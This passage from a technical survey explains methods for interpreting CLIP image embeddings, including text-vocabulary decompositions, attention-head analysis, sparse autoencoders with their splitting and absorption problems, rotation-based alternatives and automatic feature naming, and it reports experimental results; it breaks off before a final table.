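Here the rows of $C$ are the word vectors and $Q$ is a learned orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect them. $Q$ can move the text vectors as a group towards the image vectors, but the angles between word vectors stay the same, so "eagle" and "hawk" remain as close as they were.

The main loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\sum_i-\log\frac{e^{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_k/\tau}}+\sum_{i,j}\left(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_j-\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j\right)^2$$

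The left-hand part requires each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to other images, with $\tau$ controlling how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The right-hand part requires similarities between pairs of images to stay the same. If an eagle and a hawk had a cosine similarity of 0.8 before, they should still have 0.8 afterwards, even if both vectors have moved. Two further terms favour few words per image and similar words for images of the same category. The second of these terms uses category labels, so the full method isn't entirely unsupervised, although removing it made little difference in a test on videos.

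Peirone and colleagues compared the methods on the same CLIP model. The figures below are for GRACE with a 15,000-entry vocabulary drawn, like SpLiCE's, from web captions. The last row is for videos, with a different encoder and a smaller vocabulary.

| Test | Original embeddings | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 61.9% | 42.9% | 47.4% |
| Same ImageNet prediction as the original | – | 51.3% | 59.9% |
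| Right caption ranked first for a Flickr30k photograph | 67.2% | 36.4% | 48.2% |
| Recognising actions in Charades-Ego videos (mean average precision) | 31.3% | 26.9% | 26.0% |

GRACE is usually better, but both methods lose a good deal. GRACE also had the advantage of training on ImageNet, while SpLiCE needs no training. A separate test compared the distance between two videos' word weights with human ratings of the videos' similarity. The average rank correlation was 0.56 for GRACE and 0.51 for SpLiCE, but SpLiCE did better on whether the main objects were alike.

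Giving $Q$ more freedom to adjust the word vectors produces better embeddings but makes the weights a less reliable description. With a smaller vocabulary, the correlation with human ratings was 0.54 without any map, 0.51 with the orthogonal map and 0.48 with an unrestricted matrix. But without a map, the rebuilt embeddings were clearly worse at matching videos to text.

Agreement with people doesn't show that the model relies on these words. Peirone and colleagues say that they don't establish a causal relation between the decomposition and the model's behaviour on other tasks.

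### Texts for attention heads and patches

SpLiCE and GRACE start from the finished embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, first split it according to where in the network each piece comes from. Every layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, and each self-attention layer consists of several heads that mix the patches in their own way. Apart from a correction for normalisation, the image-level embedding is therefore an exact sum:

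$$\mathbf{f}=\sum_{l,h,i}\mathbf{c}_{l,h,i}+\text{other terms}$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}_{l,h,i}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the class token from position $i$, after the final projection. Summing these vectors over all positions gives a head's contribution, and summing them over all heads and layers gives a patch's contribution. Both contributions lie in CLIP's shared image-text space.

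Most of the other terms come from the layers between the attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced these terms with their averages over many images, and the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP model fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. When they did the same to the attention layers, they found that only the last four have a large direct effect. Earlier layers also affect the output indirectly, by changing the input to later heads, but this analysis doesn't measure that.

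Their algorithm TextSpan then finds descriptions that account for the variation in a head's output. It starts with 3,498 descriptions, most of them from ChatGPT, and the head's outputs for many images. It picks the description whose dot product with the outputs varies most from image to image, removes that description's direction from the outputs and from all remaining descriptions, and repeats. After it picks "a triangle", a near-synonym would account for almost none of the remaining variation, so the next pick will probably be something else.

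Accuracy was still 72.8% when each head in the last four layers was represented with 60 texts and everything else was replaced with its average. Some heads had a recognisable role. The top texts for one were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", while others specialised in colours, numbers or places. Many heads had no clear role, perhaps because the right description wasn't on the list or because several heads work together.

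The roles are accurate enough to be useful. On a test set that pastes water birds onto land backgrounds and land birds onto water, the large model was right 48% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. Replacing the place heads' outputs with averages raised this to 73%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 58% in the best of five attempts, so part of the gain may not depend on which heads are chosen.

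Splitting by patch produces heat maps, because the dot product between a text vector and each patch's contribution measures how much that patch raises or lowers the match between image and text. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object. They made a map for the correct category name, subtracted the average map for all category names and applied a threshold. The mIoU was 54.5%, against 47.5% for the best earlier method they tested. But the task was to separate a whole object from its background, given its name. A map that covers an entire eagle would score well even if it didn't distinguish the head from the beak.

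*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, applies the idea to single neurons and describes each as a sparse sum of texts. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the decomposition to other vision transformers by mapping their components linearly into CLIP's space.

### Prompts that give the answer away

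A general vocabulary may lack the right words, so several methods use a language model to suggest better ones. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*. A popular approach matches images to phrases such as "California gull, which has yellow legs", and treats the best-matching phrases as the concepts CLIP has recognised. The researchers tested this approach with wrong descriptions and with the bird's name removed.

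| Prompt | ImageNet | CUB (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 71.6% | 63.1% |
| Name with a language model's descriptions | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| Name with random descriptions | 70.1% | 62.1% |
| Descriptions only | 22.1% | 5.3% |

Nearly all of the accuracy comes from the name, so a high score for "California gull, which has yellow legs" is poor evidence that CLIP has detected the legs.

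Zang and colleagues' alternative collects concepts that apply to many categories and leaves the names out. It takes three million captioned images, finds the objects that the captions mention, and asks GPT-3 for visible features of each. It then ranks every concept $c$ by mutual information:

$$I(c)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $x$ is CLIP's similarity between the concept and an image, and $y$ is the language model's label for whether the concept is relevant to the object in the caption. Suppose "yellow beak" is relevant to half the images. If the similarity is high for exactly those images and low for the rest, $I(c)$ is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. For "popular among kids", which can't be seen in a photograph, $x$ and $y$ should be almost unrelated and $I(c)$ near zero. $I(c)$ doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a concept would also rank highly if its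 similarity were low for the relevant images and high for the rest.

For a particular dataset, the method uses the true category labels to select further among the concepts, and trains a classifier on the similarities between images and concepts. An optional step adjusts CLIP's last layer, using CLIP's own predictions as labels and the language model's list of which concepts each category has.

On the bird photographs, a classifier was right 83.4% of the time with the selected concepts and 68.5% of the time with concepts chosen at random from the language model's suggestions. People who looked at correctly classified images judged that 67% of the most heavily weighted concepts from the selected set described the image, compared with 24% from the random set. So a trained classifier can do fairly well with concepts that are mostly wrong. Accuracy alone is a weak test of a vocabulary, because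 a few hundred similarities contain much of the information in the embedding, whatever the words mean.

### Learning to propose concepts

In Zang and colleagues' method, the language model suggests concepts without access to the image. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a text-generating model that takes the image as input, and trains it to make better suggestions. No one has to supply category names or labels.

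Qwen3-VL writes several descriptions of each image. A separate CLIP model, which doesn't change during training, scores each description $c$ by how well it picks out its image $x$ from a batch $B$:

$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{t}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_x/\tau}}{\sum_{x'\in B}e^{\mathbf{t}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_{x'}/\tau}}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{t}_c$ and $\mathbf{v}_x$ are the text and image embeddings. In a batch of an eagle and a gull, with $\tau=0.1$, "a bird" scores $-\ln 2\approx -0.69$ if it has a cosine of 0.25 with both images. If "white head, dark brown body" has a cosine of 0.3 with the eagle and 0.2 with the gull, it gets a higher score for the eagle, −0.31. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring descriptions relative to low-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats ten times. Without the comparison to other images, the model drifted towards generic descriptions.

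Xiang and colleagues trained the model on unlabelled photographs of nature and tested it on eight datasets, some very different from those photographs. As in the previous method, a classifier trained on labelled images used the similarities between images and concepts. Training the model raised accuracy from 74.8% to 85.1% on the bird photographs and from 54.1% to 66.5% on images of galaxies. On average, the method beat the best of four other concept-based methods, including TextSpan, by 7.4 percentage points. Ten volunteers who compared descriptions of 39 images preferred the trained model's 96% of the time.

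These people judged how informative the descriptions were, which is better evidence than accuracy. But the score comes from CLIP, which is weak at binding attributes to the right objects. A description that swaps the colors, with "yellow head" and "white beak", might score nearly as well as the correct one. The score also applies to the description as a whole, so a wrong detail can remain if the other details fit the image well.

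### Missing words, synonyms and the remaining gap

A fixed vocabulary may lack the concept that matters. On a collection of skin photographs, Xiang and colleagues' model produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although no one had specified such objects in advance. These were coloured calibration patches that appeared mainly beside benign lesions, so a classifier could use them as a shortcut. An ordinary vocabulary might contain "orange" and "circular", but it wouldn't have a single term for the patch.

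Longer word lists help, but the gains shrink. In a test by Peirone and colleagues, GRACE's correlation with human ratings of videos was 0.42 with 79 words, 0.51 with 343 words chosen to cover most of the variation, and 0.56 with 2,139 words. They also note that some concepts may be hard to express in text.

A longer list also contains more synonyms. If "eagle" had an exact duplicate in the two-dimensional example, any split of the 0.625 between the two would be equally good. With near-duplicates, a slight change in the image can move most of the weight from one word to the other with no change in meaning. SpLiCE removes entries whose cosine similarity to another entry is above 0.9, but looser synonyms remain. Peirone and colleagues grouped a vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words and looked at the 25 strongest words for each ImageNet category. Those 25 words typically came from 16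 clusters with GRACE's calibration and from 9 without it.

Some of the words describe CLIP's associations instead of the image. SpLiCE often returned "doll" for photographs of real people in kimonos, and GRACE's strongest word for rickshaws was "tokyo". Such words can be useful for finding biases, but a word in the description isn't proof that the thing is in the picture.

Even with a complete vocabulary without synonyms, a few words probably couldn't reproduce an image embedding exactly. Peirone and colleagues argue that text vectors can't fully reconstruct an image embedding because images and text have different geometries. Strictly, this depends on how many words and which weights are allowed. Thousands of word vectors probably span all 512 dimensions, in which case some mixture of positive and negative weights would reproduce any image embedding exactly. But that mixture might need hundreds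 of words, many of them with negative weights and no relation to the picture. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights but kept the description short, the match improved only marginally, and the description gained words for things that weren't in the image. A readable description in words therefore leaves out part of the embedding, which may include visual concepts that CLIP represents but the text vectors don't capture.

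## How does a sparse autoencoder find concepts without a vocabulary?

Other methods need no word list because they learn the dictionary from the embeddings. The older ones grew out of clustering and matrix factorisation. Rocchi and colleagues describe them all as approximating a table of embeddings $A$ by a product $ZD$, where each row of $D$ is a concept direction and each row of $Z$ holds the weights for one input. The methods differ only in what $Z$ and $D$ may contain. ACE, which clusters pieces of images, allows a single 1 in each row of $Z$, so each piece belongs to exactly one cluster, and a piece of yellow beak must count as either "yellow" or "beak". CRAFT lets it be partly both, but requires every number in $Z$ and $D$ to be non-negative, so it can't reproduce the negative coordinates of a CLIP embedding. A sparse autoencoder lets the directions point anywhere but limits how many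 weights are nonzero, and it uses a trained network to compute those weights.

### From embedding to features and back

The network has an encoder, which turns an embedding $\mathbf{h}$ into feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from them. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use a common design:

$$\mathbf{a}=\text{ReLU}\big(W(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{c}\big),\qquad \mathbf{z}=S(\mathbf{a}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=D\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

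Each row of $W$ corresponds to one feature, and its dot product with the centred embedding measures how well the embedding matches that feature. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ shifts the results, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $S$ sets most of the rest to zero. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts the matrices and both bias vectors to reduce the squared error $\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$ over many images. Jacquier and colleagues' version turns each CLIP embedding into 8,192 activations.

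A small example shows how the dictionary can hold more concepts than the embedding has dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding must represent "beak", "wing" and "tail", with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{beak}}=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{wing}}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{tail}}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Suppose the rows of $W$ equal these directions and the biases are zero. A close-up of a wing has the embedding $0.8\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{wing}}=(-0.4,\,0.69)$. Its dot products are −0.4 with "beak", 0.8 with "wing" and −0.4 with "tail". ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder returns $0.8\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{wing}}$, the original embedding. The network has recovered one of three concepts from two coordinates, neither of which represents a single concept.

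This works because only one concept is present. If "beak" and "wing" both have a strength of 0.8, the embedding is $(0.4,\,0.69)$ and the dot products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. The network finds the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three concepts are equally strong, their directions cancel out and the embedding is zero, so no method could detect any of them.

A single-pass encoder can't correct the halved activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an alternative based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. In the example, it would alternate between "beak" and "wing", and their totals would approach 0.8 each.

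### Ways to enforce sparsity

Low reconstruction error alone doesn't keep the number of active features small. The earliest sparse autoencoders of this kind added an L1 penalty to the loss, the same penalty on total weight that SpLiCE uses:

$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

For the close-up of the wing, the loss is $(0.8-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=0.8-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the activation is 0.7 instead of 0.8. The penalty therefore makes active features too weak and sets any feature whose true strength is below 0.1 to zero. Jacquier and colleagues add that the penalty produces dead features, which no input activates.

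TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest activations for each image and setting the others to zero. The remaining activations don't shrink, but a photograph of empty sky gets as many features as one of a crowded street. Reconstruction also gets worse if one keeps a different number of features after training than during it.

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between images. It keeps the $B\times K$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ images. With two images and $K=2$, an image of the sky might keep one feature and an image of an eagle among branches three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). Otherwise, an image's features would depend on which other images were in its batch.

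JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. If the threshold for "wing" is 0.3, an activation of 0.2 becomes zero but one of 0.8 stays at 0.8. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) that JumpReLU's training penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

Sparsity reduces reconstruction accuracy, however it is enforced. With TopK on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, Jacquier and colleagues' autoencoders explained 77.5% of the variance with 32 active features per image, 82.4% with 64 and 87.3% with 128. Over the same range, the average monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, fell from 0.50 to 0.42. TopK doesn't constrain the activations just below its cutoff. When the researchers also penalized those activations,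 the score with 64 active features rose from 0.46 to 0.51 with no loss in reconstruction.

### Splitting

An autoencoder can rebuild embeddings well and still divide them in ways a person would not. In splitting, for example, several specialised features replace a general one, so a dictionary might have features for eagles, gulls and sparrows instead of one for "bird".

Neither part of the training objective prevents a general feature such as "bird" from splitting into narrower ones. In the formal model in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the new features all have the same direction as the old one, and each takes over its activation on a separate share of the inputs. At most one of them is active on any image, and together they contribute exactly what the general feature did, so the error and the sparsity stay the same. If the directions then shift slightly to fit eagles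 or gulls better, the error falls, so training favors splitting "bird" whenever the network has spare features.

Splitting is sometimes useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature for "bank" that divides into "investment bank" and "river bank". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on CLIP and found one feature that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for such different things. Splitting that feature would make the dictionary clearer.

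But much of what a larger dictionary adds may be repetition. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding from language models that when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The others represented much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

### Absorption

In absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive for some of the cases it should cover. Suppose the embedding of an eagle photograph is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction for "bird", $\mathbf{s}$ is what distinguishes eagles from other birds, and the two are at right angles with length 1. Separate features for $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ rebuild the embedding with two activations of 1. A single feature with the direction $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt2$ also rebuilds it exactly, with one activation of 1.41. This reduces the L1 penalty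 from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$ and the number of active features from two to one. Training therefore favours a "bird" feature that is active for gulls and sparrows but inactive for eagles.

Absorption is hard to notice because a feature's strongest examples can still all be correct, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. Someone looking at the images that most activate a "bird" feature would see only birds. To find the birds the feature misses, *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests training a linear probe for the same concept, though this requires labels. Absorption is likely where the probe responds strongly, the feature doesn't, and another active feature has a direction similar to the probe's.

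Researchers have measured absorption mostly in language models, where a standard test uses features that detect the first letter of a word. In one set of dictionaries that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. Gaps of this size would be serious for a method that is supposed to find the yellow beak in every photograph that has one.

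### Merging

Autoencoders can also merge concepts that occur together, as in the earlier calculation for "white head" and "yellow beak". This error is usually called feature composition. Bussmann and colleagues' example, "red triangle", shows that independent concepts can merge too. Suppose each image shows one object, in any of ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary of 20 features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every image with two active features. A dictionary of 100 features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per image. If there is room for 100 features, sparsity favours the combinations, and the dictionary then has features for "red triangle" and "red square" but none for "red".

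Whether a single feature for "yellow beak" is an error depends partly on how the model stores concepts. Uselis and colleagues' experiments suggested that CLIP stores each combination separately. If so, the feature describes CLIP accurately, even though a person might prefer separate features for "yellow" and "beak".

Splitting, absorption and this kind of merging all become easier as the dictionary grows, but a dictionary that is too small also causes problems. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines an autoencoder with a single feature for two concepts, one of which implies the other. The feature direction with the lowest reconstruction error lies between the general concept alone and the two combined, because rebuilding both concepts imperfectly produces less error than rebuilding only one of them well. If the directions for "bird" and "eagle" are at right angles and the concepts are equally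 strong, the best direction tilts from "bird" towards "eagle" by about 6 degrees when a tenth of the bird photographs show eagles, and by about 32 degrees when half do.

A strong sparsity penalty can have a similar effect even when the dictionary has enough features. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when one parent feature becomes cheaper than several child features. Suppose a photograph shows $k$ kinds of bird, and each kind's direction is the "bird" direction plus a distinctive part of length $\alpha$, with the distinctive parts at right angles. Let each active feature cost $\lambda$. Separate features cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. A single "bird" feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

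$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

For three birds, the limit is 0.375 when $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.06 when $\alpha=0.2$. Species that look alike have a small $\alpha$, so they are the first to disappear into the general feature. Zhang also calls this absorption, though here the parent absorbs the children. In an empirical test on a language model, the directions its autoencoders learned showed the predicted pattern.

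### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general features intact while leaving room for specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the features in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points $m$, the last of which includes the whole dictionary. The features before each cut-off must rebuild the embedding on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\left\|\mathbf{h}-\Big(\mathbf{b}+\sum_{j\le m}z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j\Big)\right\|^2$$

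An auxiliary term, omitted here, helps prevent dead features. The earliest features are included in every sum, so they have to be useful for as many images as possible. Later features only have to add what the earlier ones miss.

The eagle example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only a "bird" feature with direction $\mathbf{g}$. If that feature is active for the eagle, the first group rebuilds $\mathbf{g}$ and the squared error is 1. If another feature has absorbed the eagle and "bird" is inactive, the first group rebuilds nothing and the squared error is 2. The full dictionary can rebuild the eagle exactly in both cases, so an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error does not favour keeping "bird" active, whereas the nested loss does because it includes the first group's error. However, the inner groups are small dictionaries, so their features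 may still tilt towards common special cases, as *Feature Hedging* describes.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a language model, using an autoencoder with 65,536 features in five nested groups. At an average of 40 active features, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed only one feature per letter to detect the first letter of a word, while the ordinary version needed three. Its reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

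For CLIP, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a version that nests something else. It has no fixed groups. Instead, the network must rebuild each embedding several times with different numbers of active features, for example from the 64 strongest, then the 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary. A weighted sum of the errors is the loss:

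$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\alpha_i\left\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(k_i)}\right\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(k_i)}$ is the embedding rebuilt from the $k_i$ strongest features. The strongest features differ from image to image, so this loss doesn't assign general concepts to particular features. It only requires that the strongest activations approximate the embedding well by themselves.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 between original and rebuilt CLIP embeddings, with less than 10% of the variance unexplained and about 80% of the features at zero. In one configuration with 6,144 features, 82.9% of activations were zero, which leaves about 1,050 active features per image, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding. A description with more entries than the original is neither short nor easy to read, and its accuracy in rebuilding the embedding is unsurprising.

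Grandien and colleagues compared both versions with other autoencoders at a sparsity closer to practical use. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 features, kept the 64 strongest per image, and was trained on CLIP embeddings of captioned web images. TopK left 11.0% of the variance unexplained, nested groups left 10.7%, and Zaigrajew and colleagues' design left 11.2%. At equal sparsity, nesting hardly affects how well an autoencoder rebuilds CLIP embeddings.

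It does affect which features are active together. Grandien and colleagues linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to strong activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues' design had 1,147 features at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for TopK and 2 for nested groups. One hierarchy went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. It also placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings. The nested groups reduced absorption but mostly produced abstract features without a clear order from general to specific, so the benefit that Bussmann and colleagues found in language models only partly carried over to CLIP.

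Both versions also showed a milder form of absorption, in which a general feature stayed active alongside a specific one but tended to activate more weakly when the specific one was stronger. A "bird" activation of 0.2 could then mean either a barely visible bird or an obvious eagle. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one.

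The same comparison gives a reason not to judge autoencoders by reconstruction alone. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction, leaving only 6.1% of the variance unexplained. But it produced no links between general and specific features, and when the researchers built the hierarchy by another method, the resulting hierarchy had no clear meaning.

### Does the dictionary have to be larger than the embedding?

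All these autoencoders have several times more features than the embedding has dimensions. The usual reason given is superposition. People recognise far more than 768 visual concepts, so a 768-dimensional embedding would have to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the larger dictionary essential for this reason, but warns that the learned features aren't the only correct set. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues geometrically that a larger dictionary can describe data that lie in many more subspaces. For example, if two features are active at once, a dictionary of 768 directions allows about 295,000 possible pairs, while one of 6,144 allows about 18.9 million.

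Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, dispute that the expansion is necessary. They argue that much of the apparent entanglement arises because the concepts don't line up with the coordinate axes. In the earlier example, where "white head" lies along $(0.7, 0.7)$ and "yellow beak" along $(0.7, -0.7)$, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own coordinate without adding dimensions.

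Their method, CEDAR, learns such a rotation for a whole collection of embeddings. It subtracts the mean embedding $\mathbf{b}$, rotates the result with a matrix $U$, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values, and rotates back. Training looks for the rotation that loses the least:

$$\min_U\;\mathbb{E}\left\|\mathbf{h}-\Big(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k\big(U(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})\big)+\mathbf{b}\Big)\right\|_1$$

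The operator $\Pi_k$ sets all but the $k$ largest coordinates to zero, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute errors. The method computes $U$ as $\exp(A-A^\top)$ from an unrestricted matrix $A$, which ensures that $U$ stays a rotation. A rotation can't stretch or shrink anything, so training can reduce the error only by concentrating each embedding in a few coordinates. Training starts by keeping all coordinates, gradually lowers $k$ to 10, then varies it at random between 1 and 19.

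An earlier paper, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), also rotates CLIP embeddings onto perpendicular concepts that are sparse across images. It first tests statistically whether the embeddings have structure that a rotation would change. Independent Gaussian factors would have no such structure.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR, with 768 coordinates, to four autoencoders with 6,144 features, all trained on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They fixed the share of variance lost and counted how many active features each method needed on average:

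| Variance lost | L1 penalty | Matryoshka (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | TopK | BatchTopK | CEDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.3 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 13.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 35% | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

CEDAR does about as well as TopK when the approximation is rough, but worse when it must be more accurate. At a loss of 25%, it needs almost three times as many features as BatchTopK. Kubaty and colleagues argue that a choice from 6,144 features carries more information than a choice from 768, and they calculate how much information is needed to specify which ones are active. By that measure, CEDAR beats the Matryoshka model at all three levels of accuracy and TopK at the two rougher ones, but BatchTopK is best at all three. The measure ignores the activations' values, including whether they are negative, which only CEDAR's can be.

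The test conditions probably favoured CEDAR. Its training concentrated on about ten active coordinates, whereas the TopK and BatchTopK models were trained with 64 and 32 active features per image and then tested with fewer than ten. But models that reconstruct equally well can still preserve different information. At a loss of 35%, CEDAR tied with the L1 model for the worst score on whether images kept the same nearest neighbours.

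The user studies were more favourable to CEDAR. In one, 23 people saw eight images, each with two five-word lists, one from CEDAR and one from the Matryoshka model, and rated which list they preferred. CEDAR's lists received more of both the slight and the strong preferences. In another, 22 people saw eight images with three words from each method and marked all the relevant ones. They usually chose two or three of CEDAR's words and at most one of the Matryoshka model's. The differences are clear but come from 16 tasks, and the Matryoshka model was not the autoencoder with the best reconstruction. Because participants judged words, a good feature with a badly chosen name would also have counted as a failure.

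In the last study, 21 people rated captions that a text decoder generated from ten images. Captions from CEDAR's sparse embeddings scored nearly as well as those from the full embeddings. When the researchers kept only the largest coordinates without first rotating the embeddings, the captions rarely described the image. This is good evidence that the original axes are a poor choice, but it doesn't show that 768 axes are enough.

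In the example with three directions in two dimensions, a rotation can't give each concept its own axis. If it puts "beak" on one axis, "wing" and "tail" have to share the other, at 0.87 and −0.87, and both also have a coordinate of −0.5 on the "beak" axis. Keeping only the larger coordinate for "wing" and "tail" loses a quarter of their squared length. The two concepts then differ only by their sign on the shared axis, but CEDAR names each axis with the single word closest to its positive direction.

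CEDAR has a more general difficulty with similar concepts because its axes are at right angles. If the directions for "eagle" and "hawk" have a cosine of 0.8, at most one of them can match an axis exactly. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a rotation limits what the method can express, and suggest more flexible invertible mappings. For fine-grained concepts, which tend to be similar, this limitation matters more than the total number of axes.

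CEDAR's weaker results at higher accuracy fit the superposition argument but don't prove it. A larger dictionary can also reduce the number of active features by merging concepts, as when 100 features each represented one combination of ten colours and ten shapes. Fewer active features may therefore mean that the autoencoder has found more concepts or stored more combinations.

Studies of the features themselves disagree about how large the dictionary should be. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* finds that sparsity and a wide dictionary contribute most to making features monosemantic. Klotz and colleagues compared features with human-labelled attributes in bird photographs, using dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP embeddings. After correcting for chance matches, which become more common as the dictionary grows, they got the best agreement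 at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for nested groups, both smaller than the embedding. TopK did best at 2,048, but when the researchers edited a single attribute in a photograph, the matching features of large TopK dictionaries often failed to respond. The two studies' results don't directly contradict each other, because a larger dictionary can split "bird" into species, which makes each feature purer but leaves none that matches "bird". Klotz and colleagues' small dictionaries also only had to describe birds, and a collection that includes rooms, vehicles and street signs as well probably needs more features.

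## How do discovered features get their names?

A sparse autoencoder describes an image with feature activations, such as "feature 3107: 0.8, feature 512: 0.4", which people can't interpret until the features have names. A dictionary with thousands of features needs an automatic naming method. A name is a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and it can be wrong even if the feature is monosemantic.

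### The nearest word

In a dual encoder, features and words are vectors in the same space, so the simplest method picks the word whose embedding is closest to the feature's direction. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP embeddings of web images. They then compared each feature direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ with the embeddings $\mathbf{t}_v$ of a list $V$ of 20,000 common English words:

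$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v\in V}\;\cos(\mathbf{d}_j,\mathbf{t}_v)$$

Training does not use the word list, so a concept that has no word in the list can still have a feature, unlike in SpLiCE. The feature will have a poor name, however.

The modality gap does limited harm here. Each word embedding is the sum of a part $\mathbf{m}$ that all words share and a distinctive part $\mathbf{u}_v$. If the word embedding and the feature direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ both have length 1, their cosine is $\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{u}_v$. The first term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word scores highest. The method fails if a concept's direction in images differs from the distinctive part of its word embedding.

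To test the names, Rao and colleagues sorted the features by their cosine with the chosen word and sampled five each from the top, middle and bottom. For each feature, 22 people saw the name and twelve strongly activating images, and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. They also rated nine coordinates of CLIP's own embedding, with names from the activation-based method explained below. The autoencoder's features scored higher on both questions. Features with a low cosine were less consistent, so the cosine can serve as a rough measure of confidence. But the comparison changed both the units and the naming method, so we can't tell from it which naming method is better.

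A test with labels was less favourable. Rao and colleagues used 102 labelled scene attributes as the word list and measured the overlap between predicted and true attributes for each image, with the same formula as the IoU. The named features scored 18.3%, while comparing each image directly with the attribute words scored 22.0%, so using the features lost some accuracy.

The named features then became the inputs to a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that predicts categories from a weighted sum of concept activations. A reader can see which concepts contributed most to a prediction, such as "corrosion" for a junkyard. The accuracies below are for one CLIP model:

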